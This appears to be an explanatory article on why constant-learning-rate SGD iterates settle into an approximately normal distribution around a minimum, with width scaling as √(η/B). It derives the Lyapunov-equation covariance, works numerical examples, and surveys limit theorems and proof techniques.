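# The normal distribution of SGD iterates near a minimum: learning rate, batch size and gradient noise

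## What does it mean that SGD iterates become normally distributed near a minimum?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model's parameters to data in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the data. Engineers train most neural networks with SGD or a close relative. If the step size stays constant, the parameters approach the values that fit best and then keep fluctuating around them. For small steps, and under conditions on the loss and the sampling, these fluctuations approximately follow a normal distribution whose width depends on the step size, the sample size and the shape of the loss around the minimum.

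### The update and its noise

A loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ, a vector of d numbers, fits a single example z. The average of ℓ over examples is the function L(θ) that training should make small. Its gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes, one for each parameter, and ordinary gradient descent moves repeatedly against it. On a large dataset the full gradient is expensive, so SGD replaces it with an average over a mini-batch, a random handful of B examples:

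θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η g_k, where g_k = (1/B) [∇ℓ(θ_k; z_1) + … + ∇ℓ(θ_k; z_B)].

Here η is the learning rate (usually called the "step size" in the optimisation literature), B is the batch size, and θ_k is the iterate after k updates. The mini-batch gradient g_k has expected value ∇L(θ_k) at θ_k, and its deviation from that value is the gradient noise.

Two matrices describe the neighbourhood of a minimum θ*. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of L at θ*. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures, which are large in directions where the loss rises steeply and small in flat directions. The noise covariance C is the covariance matrix of the gradient of one random example at θ*. Averaging B independent examples divides the covariance by B, so the mini-batch gradient has covariance C/B. This step is simple, but *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient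 Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) points out that a lot of earlier work assumed the noise matrix, or estimated it from running iterates, instead of deriving it from how the batches are drawn. H and C generally differ, but when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correctly specified, both equal the Fisher information at θ*.

### Why a constant learning rate keeps the iterates moving

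At the minimum, ∇L(θ*) = 0. The steps of gradient descent shrink with the gradient as it approaches θ*, so it can converge with a fixed η. A mini-batch gradient at θ* is zero only on average over all possible batches, so an SGD iterate that landed exactly on θ* would leave it at the next update, by a random displacement with covariance η²C/B. The exception is a model that fits every example so well that each example's gradient is zero at θ*. Then C = 0 and the motion dies out.

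A one-dimensional example in Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, makes the sizes concrete. Take L(θ) = θ²/2, whose minimum is at zero, and add standard normal noise w_k to each gradient. The update is then

θ_{k+1} = (1 − η)θ_k + ηw_k.

Without the noise and with η = 0.1, the distance to the minimum falls by a tenth at each step, so less than 1/30,000 of it remains after 100 steps. The noise makes the variance of θ_k level off at η/(2 − η), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.23 for η = 0.1 and 0.07 for η = 0.01. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore narrows the spread by a factor of only about three.

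The distribution of the iterates therefore settles down, while the iterates themselves keep moving. If the algorithm draws every mini-batch afresh, the next iterate depends on the past only through the present one, so the iterates form a Markov chain. With a constant η, the chain's transition rule is the same at every step. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) used this in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* to study strongly convex losses, whose curvature stays above some positive constant everywhere. They showed that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, which is a distribution that θ_{k+1} follows whenever θ_k does. The distribution of θ_k approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. If a thousand training runs differ only in their random batches and all stop after the same large number of updates, the histogram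 of their endpoints approximates the stationary distribution. Running all of them twice as long would not make the histogram narrower.

### Three limits that go by the same name

Normality here means convergence in distribution to a normal law. Random vectors X_n converge in distribution to a law μ if, for every bounded continuous function f, the expected value of f(X_n) approaches the expected value of f under μ. The classical central limit theorem is an example. If n independent draws come from a distribution with finite variance, the difference between their average and the true mean, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. Without the factor √n, this difference would converge to zero, and the limit would be a single point.

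SGD has analogues of this theorem because an iterate accumulates many small noise terms. However, "asymptotic normality" may refer to quite different quantities in different SGD papers.

| What becomes normal | Learning rate | Centre | Rescaling of the deviation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate θ_k | constant η | θ* | divide by √(η/B) | k → ∞, then η → 0 |
| Last iterate θ_k | η_k proportional to 1/k | θ* | multiply by √k | k → ∞ |
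| Average of n iterates | shrinking more slowly than 1/k | θ* | multiply by √n | n → ∞ |
| Average of n iterates | constant η | mean of the stationary distribution | multiply by √n | n → ∞, η fixed |

#### The last iterate at a constant rate

This is the result in the first row. It involves two limits, and their order matters. First k goes to infinity at a fixed η, which brings the iterate to its stationary distribution. That distribution depends on the whole distribution of the noise, so we generally can't write it down exactly. In the one-dimensional example, it is exactly normal only because the noise is normal. Then η goes to zero, and the stationary distribution shrinks to the point θ*, so to see its shape we divide θ_k − θ* by √η. In the example, the rescaled variance is 1/(2 − η), which tends to 1/2.

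Chen and colleagues showed that for smooth, strongly convex losses, the long-run distribution of (θ_k − θ*)/√η approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as η falls. With a smaller η, each iterate combines more past noise terms, and in the limit only the mean and covariance of the noise matter. The covariance of the limit solves the Lyapunov equation, a matrix equation in H and C. For mini-batches, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman divide by √(η/B) instead, which also removes the effect of batch size. After a long run with a small learning rate, θ_k is therefore roughly normal around θ* with covariance (η/B)Σ, where Σ depends only on the curvature and the noise at the minimum. Further training at the same η and B does not change this spread.

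#### The last iterate at a shrinking rate

If the learning rate η_k instead falls during training, the iterates can converge to θ* itself. *Stochastic Approximation* (Lai and Yuan, 2021), a historical review, explains the two classical requirements: the squares of the learning rates must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out, and the rates themselves must have an infinite sum, so that the algorithm can reach the minimum from any starting point. Rates proportional to 1/k meet both. Because the transition rule changes at every step, there is no stationary distribution to rescale, and the deviation θ_k − θ* must be multiplied by √k, which grows with the number of updates.

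The width of the resulting normal distribution is sensitive to the constant in front of 1/k. In one dimension, with curvature h, gradient noise of variance σ² and η_k = 1/(bk), the limiting variance given by Lai and Yuan is

(σ²/h²) · 1/(t(2 − t)), with t = b/h between 0 and 2.

The best choice is b = h. Setting b to 0.5h or 1.5h raises the variance by a third, and b = 1.9h makes it more than five times as large. The ideal schedule therefore requires the curvature, which the user seldom knows, and in many dimensions a single constant cannot suit all curvatures. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains*, identify this poor dependence on conditioning (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest) as the weakness of 1/k schedules. It is one reason constant rates are popular despite the fluctuations.

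#### The average of many iterates

Averaging the iterates avoids the tuning problem, because no constant has to match the curvature. The learning rate shrinks more slowly, as k^(−a) with a between 1/2 and 1, and the estimate is the mean of the first n iterates instead of the last one. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that √n times the deviation of this mean from θ* approaches a normal distribution, with the sandwich covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹ for batches of one. For estimating a Gaussian's mean from a stream of samples, the averaged iterate has the same limiting covariance as the ordinary sample mean, so SGD loses no accuracy to first order.

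One can also average the iterates at a constant η. In *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proved a central limit theorem for such averages that covers even some non-convex and non-smooth losses, provided the loss grows at least quadratically far from the origin. The normal distribution is centred on the mean of the stationary distribution, which need not be θ*. If the loss rises more steeply on one side of the minimum than on the other, the iterates spend more time on the gentler side. Dieuleveut and colleagues found that for smooth, strongly convex losses the gap between this mean and θ* is of order η, and that it vanishes when the loss is quadratic.

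The same bias matters much more for the average than for the last iterate. The last iterate fluctuates on the scale √η, so an offset of order η becomes negligible by comparison as η goes to zero. Averaging n iterates reduces the random error like 1/√n but doesn't reduce the offset. Once n is well beyond 1/η², which is 10,000 iterates for η = 0.01 up to constants that depend on the problem, the offset is larger than the random error and the average is measurably different from the minimum.

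In the one-dimensional example, the loss is quadratic and the bias is zero, so the spreads can be compared directly. After 10,000 updates at a constant η = 0.01, the last iterate has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the average of all 10,000 iterates has a standard deviation of very nearly 0.01. Under η_k = 1/k, the last iterate has a standard deviation of 0.01. Using the formula for one of these quantities to estimate another can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of about seven in this example.

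### Two different minima

The meaning of θ* is also ambiguous. Chewi distinguishes the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples in a dataset, from the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Each has its own minimiser, and SGD can be used to minimise either risk.

In one-pass SGD, every update uses examples that the algorithm has never seen, so the mini-batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and the iterates move toward the population minimum. However, the data run out after n/B updates, while a stationary distribution describes the iterates after arbitrarily many. The influence of the starting point fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) updates, where λ is the smallest curvature, so the stationary distribution is a good approximation only if n/B is much larger than 1/(ηλ).

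Neural-network training usually goes over the same examples many times. The minibatch gradients then estimate the gradient of the training loss, so the iterates fluctuate around the minimum of that loss, and H and C have to be evaluated there, over the training set. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman find that when the algorithm draws B distinct examples from a fixed set of n, the noise covariance is multiplied by (1 − B/n). For B = 128 and n = 50,000 this factor is 0.997, so the correction is negligible. At B = n the factor is zero, and SGD becomes gradient descent. With fresh data, a batch of the same size would still leave noise of covariance C/B.

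Fluctuations around the training minimum don't directly show how far that minimum is from the population minimum. In regular problems this gap is of order 1/√n and fixed by the data, while lowering the learning rate η can make the fluctuations as small as desired. The gap must be accounted for in a confidence interval for the population parameter, but it is irrelevant to the dynamics of training on a given dataset. Below, θ* denotes the minimum of the loss whose gradient SGD estimates, and the training or population loss is specified where the difference matters.

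### A short history

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, began this line of work by looking for the level at which an experiment with noisy responses gives a chosen average response. They proved convergence for steps of order 1/n but did not derive a limiting distribution. They also suggested averaging a group of observations before each move, as mini-batch SGD does. Chung (1954), Sacks (1958) and Fabian (1968) proved normal limits for shrinking steps. Work on constant steps came later, including a three-page note by Kaniovskii (1981), *A limit theorem for processes of stochastic optimization and estimation with constant step*. Pflug (1986), in *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size*, studied the asymptotic laws by letting the number of updates go to infinity and then the step go to zero. Averaging developed separately, from Nemirovski and Yudin in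 the late 1970s to Ruppert (1988) and then Polyak and Juditsky (1992), whose method in *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging* reaches the best possible rate without knowledge of the Hessian. Machine learning researchers took up the constant-step theory around 2016, when Mandt, Hoffman and Blei modelled SGD near a minimum as a diffusion, a continuous-time random motion. Markov-chain analyses followed soon after. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, describe the smooth, strongly convex case as well understood. Their theorems concern minima flatter than quadratic, where both the √η scale and the normal shape generally fail.

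## Why do the fluctuations scale with the square root of learning rate over batch size?

In each update near the minimum θ*, the slope of the loss reduces the iterate's distance from θ* by a fraction proportional to η, and the randomness of the batch displaces the iterate by an amount proportional to η/√B. The iterates spread out until these two effects balance. Writing this balance as an equation gives the factor √(η/B) and the matrix Σ that determines the shape of the distribution.

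### The balance between curvature and noise

Let e_k = θ_k − θ* be the error of the iterate after k updates. The gradient of L is zero at θ*, so close to the minimum a first-order Taylor expansion gives ∇L(θ_k) ≈ He_k. The mini-batch gradient is then He_k + ξ_k, where the noise ξ_k has mean zero and covariance C/B. Substituting this into the SGD update gives

e_{k+1} = (I − ηH)e_k − ηξ_k,

where I is the identity matrix. This recursion ignores the part of the gradient that is quadratic in e_k, and it uses the noise covariance at θ* even though the iterate is slightly elsewhere. Both simplifications are consistent with the result. If the errors have size √(η/B), the neglected part of the gradient has size η/B, which is much smaller than the linear part when η/B is small. The noise covariance also changes little over such a short distance.

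Now let V_k be the covariance matrix of e_k. The algorithm draws a fresh batch at every step, so ξ_k is uncorrelated with e_k and the covariances of the two terms add:

V_{k+1} = (I − ηH)V_k(I − ηH) + (η²/B)C.

In the stationary distribution the covariance is the same before and after a step, so V_{k+1} = V_k = V. Multiplying out the product, cancelling V on both sides and dividing by η leaves

HV + VH = (η/B)C + ηHVH.

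For the linear recursion this equation is exact. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that it has a unique solution, and that V_k converges to it, whenever η is below 2/h_max, where h_max is the largest curvature. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the same equation and point out that the noise only needs a finite covariance. It doesn't have to be normal. (Their C is the covariance of the whole mini-batch gradient, so it already contains the 1/B.)

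The last term, ηHVH, is what makes the exact equation awkward. In the coordinates where H is diagonal, each of its entries is at most ηh_max/2 times the corresponding entry of HV + VH. For small η we can therefore drop it:

HV + VH = (η/B)C.

The equation is linear, so its solution is V = (η/B)Σ, where Σ solves the Lyapunov equation HΣ + ΣH = C. Since neither η nor B appears in the Lyapunov equation, they affect the covariance only through the factor η/B. Standard deviations are square roots of variances, so they scale with √(η/B).

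### Where the η and the 1/B come from

The bookkeeping is easiest to follow in a single direction, with curvature h and a gradient noise of variance σ² per example. An update multiplies the error by 1 − ηh and hence its variance v by (1 − ηh)², which is about 1 − 2ηh. So the curvature removes 2ηhv per step, while the batch adds η²σ²/B. The two are equal when

v = (η²σ²/B) / (2ηh) = ησ²/(2hB).

Each step multiplies the gradient noise by η, so it adds variance proportional to η². The curvature pulls the iterates back toward the minimum at a rate proportional to η, which cancels one power and leaves a variance proportional to η. Averaging over B examples divides the noise variance by B but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the standard deviation of the iterates scales as √(η/B).

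Unrolling the recursion leads to the same scale by a different route. An iterate is a weighted sum of all past noise terms:

e_k ≈ −η[ξ_{k−1} + (1 − ηh)ξ_{k−2} + (1 − ηh)²ξ_{k−3} + …].

*A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* (2024) gives the matching formula for the covariance in many dimensions, a sum of the terms (η²/B)(I − ηH)^m C(I − ηH)^m over all past steps m. The weights fade after about 1/(ηh) steps, so the iterate contains roughly that many noise terms, each with standard deviation ησ/√B. The standard deviation of a sum of n independent terms grows like √n, which gives

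(ησ/√B) · √(1/(ηh)) = σ√(η/(hB)),

correct up to a factor of √2. A tenfold cut in η makes each displacement ten times smaller, but ten times as many of them accumulate, so the spread falls only by √10. This accumulation also produces the normal shape.

### How many steps the balance takes

A direction with curvature h has a relaxation time of 1/(ηh) steps. Without noise, k updates multiply the initial error by (1 − ηh)^k ≈ e^(−ηhk), so about 37% of it remains after 1/(ηh) steps. The same factor is the correlation between two iterates k steps apart in the stationary distribution. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also find that the loss landscape gives each Hessian direction a correlation time inversely proportional to its curvature.

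The variance settles twice as fast as the error, because it involves the square of the same factor. For a run that starts exactly at θ*,

v_k ≈ (ησ²/(2hB)) · (1 − e^(−2ηhk)).

Early on, when k is much smaller than 1/(ηh), the variance is approximately η²σ²k/B. This does not depend on the curvature, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. With η = 0.01, this phase lasts about 10 steps in a direction of curvature 10, but about 100,000 steps in a direction of curvature 0.001. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) derives a formula of this type for each direction and concludes that the iterates of a neural network keep spreading along nearly flat directions throughout training. A stationary distribution may therefore describe the steep directions of a network well but be irrelevant to its flat ones.

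The number of steps needed to relax does not depend on batch size, but larger batches use more data per step, so the relaxation time measured in examples is B/(ηh). The ratio η/B therefore determines both the width of the fluctuations and the amount of data needed to reach that width. Reducing the variance of the fluctuations by a factor of four, whether by lowering η or raising B, means that relaxation takes four times as many examples.

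### The continuous-time picture

Many papers replace the discrete updates with a process in continuous time, for which the whole stationary distribution has a simple formula. If each update takes a time η, so that t = ηk, the process is

dθ = −H(θ − θ*)dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW.

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time dt are independent and normal with variance dt. Over one update, dt = η, so the noise term has covariance (η/B)C · η = η²C/B, as in SGD. A process like this one, with a linear pull toward a centre and constant normal noise, is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

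Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, made this approximation under four assumptions. The batch noise is normal, its covariance is constant over the region that the iterates occupy, the loss is quadratic in that region, and the steps are small enough for the difference between discrete and continuous time not to matter. The stationary distribution is then exactly normal, with the covariance (η/B)Σ found above. In the longer paper *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), they obtain the covariance equation from an integral over past noise. Written without the factor η/B, the integral is

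Σ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Hs) C e^(−Hs) ds,

the continuous version of the sum of fading noise terms. *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021) checks the result in the opposite direction. It inserts a normal density into the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probability density of a diffusion changes over time, and finds that the density stays the same if its covariance satisfies the Lyapunov equation.

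The continuous picture also describes the approach to the balance. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, start from the discrete update and derive coupled equations for the mean and the covariance of the parameters during training. Near a minimum, the leading terms of their covariance equation are

dV/dt = −(HV + VH) + (η/B)C.

The first term describes how curvature reduces the variance, and the second describes how noise from the batches increases it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the Lyapunov equation again.

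Ignashin and colleagues object to the Brownian picture on the grounds that its noise has the wrong order. Brownian motion moves by about √η in a time η, while the random part of an SGD step has size η. In the equation above, the prefactor √(η/B) makes up the difference, but it also makes the noise vanish as η goes to zero. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman make this precise. Over a fixed stretch of continuous time, with B fixed, the path of the iterates converges to gradient flow, the noiseless motion down the gradient. Only the deviations from this path, magnified by √(B/η), converge to a random process. For a start at θ* the magnified deviation U follows

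dU = −HU dt + C^(1/2) dW,

which contains neither η nor B and has stationary covariance Σ. The objection is therefore correct about the raw iterates, and it leaves the small-step covariance intact. It matters more at learning rates where ηHVH is no longer negligible. Extending the limit from a fixed stretch of time to the stationary distribution takes a further argument, which the convergence theorems supply.

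### The spread in each direction

The Lyapunov equation has a simple solution in the eigenbasis of H, the coordinates whose axes point along the directions of curvature h_1, …, h_d. There H is diagonal, and the entry of HΣ + ΣH in row i and column j is (h_i + h_j)Σ_ij. Therefore

Σ_ij = C_ij/(h_i + h_j).

The variance of the iterates along direction i is (η/B) · C_ii/(2h_i), so it rises with the noise in that direction and falls with the curvature. Two directions have correlated fluctuations exactly when their gradient noise is correlated. The mean squared distance of the iterates from the minimum is the sum of the variances, (η/2B) tr(H⁻¹C), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

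The sandwich covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹, which applies to averages of iterates, has entries C_ij/(h_i h_j) in the same coordinates. For a given noise level, the variance of the last iterate therefore scales as 1/h, while the variance of the average scales as 1/h². Multiplying the last iterate's covariance by a single number thus cannot, in general, give the covariance of the average.

Two special cases show how much the shape depends on the noise. If C = H, as for a correctly specified likelihood, then Σ = I/2 and every direction has the same variance, η/(2B), because steeper directions pull the iterate back harder but their gradient noise variance is larger in the same proportion. If instead C = σ²I, so the noise is equally strong in all directions, the variance is ησ²/(2h_iB), inversely proportional to the curvature. A direction that is 100 times flatter then has fluctuations ten times as wide.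 Liu and colleagues also solve the mixture C = σ²I + aH, for which the variance at small step sizes is (η/2B)(a + σ²/h_i). In sufficiently flat directions the σ² part dominates, even if it is a small share of the total noise. The form of C in a real network has to be measured.

The variance along each coordinate depends on the orientation of the noise as well as its strength. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman simulated an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in two dimensions with curvatures 1 and 0.1, and rotated a noise matrix with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 relative to the curvature axes. Changing the angle shifted variance from one coordinate to the other, although the total noise and the batch size stayed the same. Noise with the same trace but equal strength in all directions could not reproduce the correlations between the coordinates.

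### The loss above the minimum

Because the iterates keep fluctuating, their average loss is higher than L(θ*). Near the minimum the difference is ½e_kᵀHe_k, and its expected value is ½tr(HV) = (η/2B) tr(HΣ). We do not need to solve for Σ to evaluate this. Taking the trace of both sides of HΣ + ΣH = C gives 2tr(HΣ) = tr C, a step that Mandt and colleagues also use, so

average excess loss = (η/4B) tr C.

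The Hessian cancels out of the excess loss. A given displacement raises the loss more along a steep direction, but the curvature reduces the mean squared displacement by the same factor, so direction i contributes ηC_ii/(4B). Two minima with very different shapes therefore have the same excess loss if the total gradient noise is the same.

#### An example in two dimensions

Take curvatures of 10 and 1, so H = diag(10, 1), with noise covariance C = [[4, 1], [1, 2]], learning rate η = 0.01 and batch size B = 32. The eigenbasis solution gives

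- Σ_11 = 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2,
- Σ_22 = 2/(1 + 1) = 1,
- Σ_12 = 1/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.091.

Multiplying by η/B = 0.0003125 and taking square roots gives standard deviations of about 0.0079 in the steep direction and 0.0177 in the flat one. The iterates spread less than half as far in the steep direction, even though the gradient noise there has twice the variance. The correlation between the two coordinates is about 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the gradient noise.

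The trace of C is 6, so the average excess loss is 0.01 · 6/(4 · 32) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. Two thirds of it comes from the steep direction, even though the iterates spread less in that direction. The relaxation times are 10 steps in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one.

The neglected term ηHVH makes little difference here. Solving the exact equation gives standard deviations of 0.0081 and 0.0177 and an excess loss of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 4% higher than the approximate loss. The error is larger in the steep direction, where ηh = 0.1.

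Quadrupling the batch size to 128 halves the standard deviations, to about 0.0040 and 0.0088, and cuts the excess loss to a quarter. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0025 at the original batch size has the same effect but raises the relaxation times to 40 and 400 steps.

### Why the training loss falls after a learning-rate cut

Training curves often flatten out at a constant learning rate and drop again soon after the user lowers it. The excess-loss formula explains this even if the iterates keep fluctuating around the same minimum. In the example, cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the stationary excess loss from 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The extra loss above the new level decays over about 50 steps in the steep direction and about 500 in the flat direction, so the loss first drops sharply and then levels off slowly. Starting with the smaller rate would have made the initial approach to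 the minimum ten times slower.

The drop requires noise that persists at the minimum. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) compares this case with one in which the noise vanishes there, as in a model that fits every example. Persistent noise leaves a floor that only a decaying learning rate removes. SGD has no such floor when the noise vanishes, and the paper finds a constant rate optimal in that case. Averaging the iterates can also reduce the noise in the final model. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) explains, for a quadratic loss, that averaging smooths a trajectory that is still noisy, whereas decay reduces the noise that enters each update, so the iterates themselves fluctuate less.

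A large network is usually still improving when its learning rate falls, so its loss never reaches a stationary level. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, extend the formula to this situation. In their quadratic model, the expected loss is the sum of a noiseless part, which depends only on the accumulated learning rate τ = η_1 + … + η_k, and an excess due to noise. At a slowly changing rate the excess is

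(η/4B) tr[C(I − e^(−2Hτ))].

Directions that have had time to relax contribute their full share to the excess, and flatter ones contribute less. Once most of the noise lies in relaxed directions, the excess is again (η/4B) tr C, even if the flat directions are still far from the minimum.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on CIFAR-5M, an image dataset. They compared the loss curve of a run with a constant learning rate to those of runs with decaying rates, at equal τ, and predicted the difference from the change in learning rate and the measured gradient noise. The optimiser rescales gradients, so they used the covariance of the rescaled gradients. A single coefficient of 0.21 fitted the curves closely across schedules, model sizes and training lengths, while the theory gives 0.25. However, they fitted this coefficient without including the change in noise covariance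 between the two runs, which typically contributes three to ten times less than the term they kept. For simpler networks, including it could make the fit worse, and they could not explain why. The experiment is good evidence that the drop in loss is proportional to the learning rate times the noise, but weaker evidence for the factor of 1/4.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) applies the formula to language models with 164 million parameters. To predict the loss after the learning rate decays to zero, it subtracts (η/4B) times the trace of the rescaled noise covariance from the loss at a constant rate, and it reports that the predictions agree with the actual runs. However, it measures error relative to the entire remaining loss, so the error relative to the drop in loss can be larger. The gradient noise also rose slowly during training in these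 runs, so the predicted drop from cutting the learning rate grew over time.

### A direct test of the scaling

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman tested the dependence on η/B by running SGD on a ten-dimensional problem with curvatures from 1 to 100 and a random noise matrix. They used eight combinations of η (0.001, 0.002 or 0.005) and B (32, 64 or 128), with 600 runs for each and up to 20,000 updates per run. They then computed the average of e_kᵀHe_k, which is twice the excess loss, and divided it by η/B. Under the small-step formula, this ratio should be ½tr C ≈ 10.22 for every combination.

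The eight curves collapsed onto a common level near this prediction. Before rescaling, the predicted levels range from about 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻³, a factor of 20. (The paper describes the range of η/B as two orders of magnitude, but the listed settings span a factor of about 20.)

The agreement should not be perfect at the largest learning rate, where ηh_max = 0.5. A separate experiment on the same problem, with η = 0.005, B = 64 and 2,000 runs, measured the discrepancy. The measured values were within about 1% of the solution of the exact equation, which is 11.05 after rescaling, 8% above the small-step level. The collapse therefore holds only to leading order, as the derivation implies, and most of the remaining difference comes from the term ηHVH.

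The simulation confirms the balance of curvature and noise for a loss that is quadratic by construction, so it doesn't test whether a real loss is close enough to quadratic. The plotted quantity depends on C only through its trace, so it would look the same if the noise were spread evenly over all directions, and it can't confirm the individual entries of Σ. Mandt and colleagues compared covariances directly for linear and logistic regression. They plotted the predicted ellipses over those of the actual iterates and described the match as close. Liu and colleagues, however, think the predicted distributions in the first figure of the 2017 paper generally deviate from the experimental ones, and that the small-step equation is acceptable only when the learning rate is small.

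## Which theorems establish the normal limit, and how accurate is it?

The balance between curvature and noise gives the covariance of a linear recursion whose noise has the same distribution at every step. A real loss is seldom exactly quadratic, and its gradient noise usually changes with the parameters. The limit theorems show that both effects become negligible at small learning rates, and that the whole distribution approaches the normal one. Recent versions also show that, at a fixed learning rate η, the distance between the rescaled iterate's distribution and its normal limit is at most of order √η, and that this order cannot be improved in general.

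### What the theorems assume

Most constant-rate theorems assume that the loss is strongly convex and smooth, which means that its curvature is everywhere at least some m > 0 and at most some constant M. A gradient step with η ≤ 1/M then cannot overshoot the minimum. If two SGD runs start at different points but receive the same noise, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηm. The iterates therefore stay near θ*, and their distribution converges to the same stationary distribution from any starting point.

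The noise must have a finite variance, since otherwise C would not exist. Bounds on the error usually also require a finite third moment, because rare large gradients slow the approach to normality. Finally, the Hessian must vary smoothly near θ*, so that the gradient at a distance |e| from the minimum differs from its linear approximation He by at most a multiple of |e|².

The theorems differ most in how the noise may depend on the iterate. Chen and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution at every iterate, which is rarely true in mini-batch SGD. For linear regression with input x and target y, the gradient of one example is x(xᵀθ − y), and its random part grows as θ moves away from θ*. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, allow the noise to depend on the iterate. They require that the gradients of a random example at any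 two parameter vectors differ, in root mean square, by at most a constant times the distance between the vectors. Ridge regression and regularised logistic regression with bounded inputs satisfy this condition.

Many of the theorems treat a generic noise term and divide the error by √η. For mini-batches of size B, dividing by √(η/B) instead gives the same limiting covariance Σ.

### How the proof works

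Let e_k = θ_k − θ* as before. Without any approximation, the SGD update is

e_{k+1} = (I − ηH)e_k − ηξ*_k − ηr_k − ηd_k.

Here ξ*_k is the mini-batch gradient evaluated at θ*, which is pure noise. The term r_k = ∇L(θ_k) − He_k is the nonlinear part of the gradient, and d_k is the difference between the noise at θ_k and the noise at θ*. Keslin and Wu unroll this recursion into four parts: the fading effect of the starting point and weighted sums of the ξ*_k, the r_k and the d_k. The proof has to show that only the sum of the ξ*_k contributes to the limit.

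The argument begins with a bound on the size of the error. A noiseless gradient step multiplies the distance to θ* by at most 1 − ηm, and fresh noise is uncorrelated with the current error. If s bounds the total variance of a single example's gradient, then

E|e_{k+1}|² ≤ (1 − ηm)² E|e_k|² + η²s/B.

In the long run E|e_k|² is therefore at most ηs/(mB), so the error has size √(η/B). (If the noise variance grows with |e_k|², a slightly stronger condition on η absorbs the growth.)

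Since r_k is at most a constant multiple of |e_k|², its average size is of order η/B. The recursion multiplies each r_k by η and in effect sums about the last 1/(ηm) of them, so their total contribution is also of order η/B. Dividing by √(η/B) leaves √(η/B), which goes to zero.

The change in the noise, d_k, is larger, with a standard deviation proportional to |e_k|/√B, or about √η/B. But each d_k has mean zero given the past, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Their sum has a variance of order η² · (η/B²) · 1/(ηm), and so a standard deviation of order η/B, the same as for the nonlinear part. It therefore vanishes after rescaling, which is why theorems can replace state-dependent noise by its value at θ*. If the terms all pointed the same way, their sum would be of order √η and would not vanish.

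Dividing by √(η/B) leaves a weighted sum of past noise terms from the linear recursion, with smaller weights on older terms. As η falls, more terms contribute meaningfully to the sum, and no single term makes up a noticeable share of it. A central limit theorem for weighted sums then gives a normal limit, and the sum's covariance converges to Σ.

#### From a finite stretch to the stationary distribution

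A central limit theorem for a fixed number of relaxation times does not by itself describe the iterates after arbitrarily many updates, since small errors might accumulate. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, rules out this accumulation by working with blocks of T/η updates, for a fixed T. If the rescaled iterate starts from the normal limit, its distribution moves by at most c√η after one block. Because of strong convexity, each block also reduces the distance between any two starting distributions to a fraction q < 1 of its former value, provided the distance also accounts for the noise process.

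Let D be the distance between the stationary distribution and the normal limit. A block leaves the stationary distribution unchanged and moves the normal one by at most c√η, so D ≤ qD + c√η. Therefore D ≤ c√η/(1 − q). The total error stays of order √η because errors from earlier blocks shrink geometrically.

### What the constant-rate theorems prove

The classical result follows Pflug's order of limits, with k → ∞ before η → 0. Chen and colleagues prove it without following individual noise terms. They write the condition that one update leaves the distribution unchanged in terms of its characteristic function φ(t), the expected value of e^{itᵀY}, where Y is the rescaled iterate. As η → 0, the condition becomes an equation that the normal distribution with covariance Σ satisfies. In one dimension it is

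2hφ′(t) = −σ²tφ(t), with φ(0) = 1,

and its only solution is exp(−σ²t²/(4h)), the characteristic function of a normal distribution with variance σ²/(2h). For the general case their main theorem has to assume that the equation has only one solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, prove convergence without this assumption, and they credit an earlier paper with having settled the point already.

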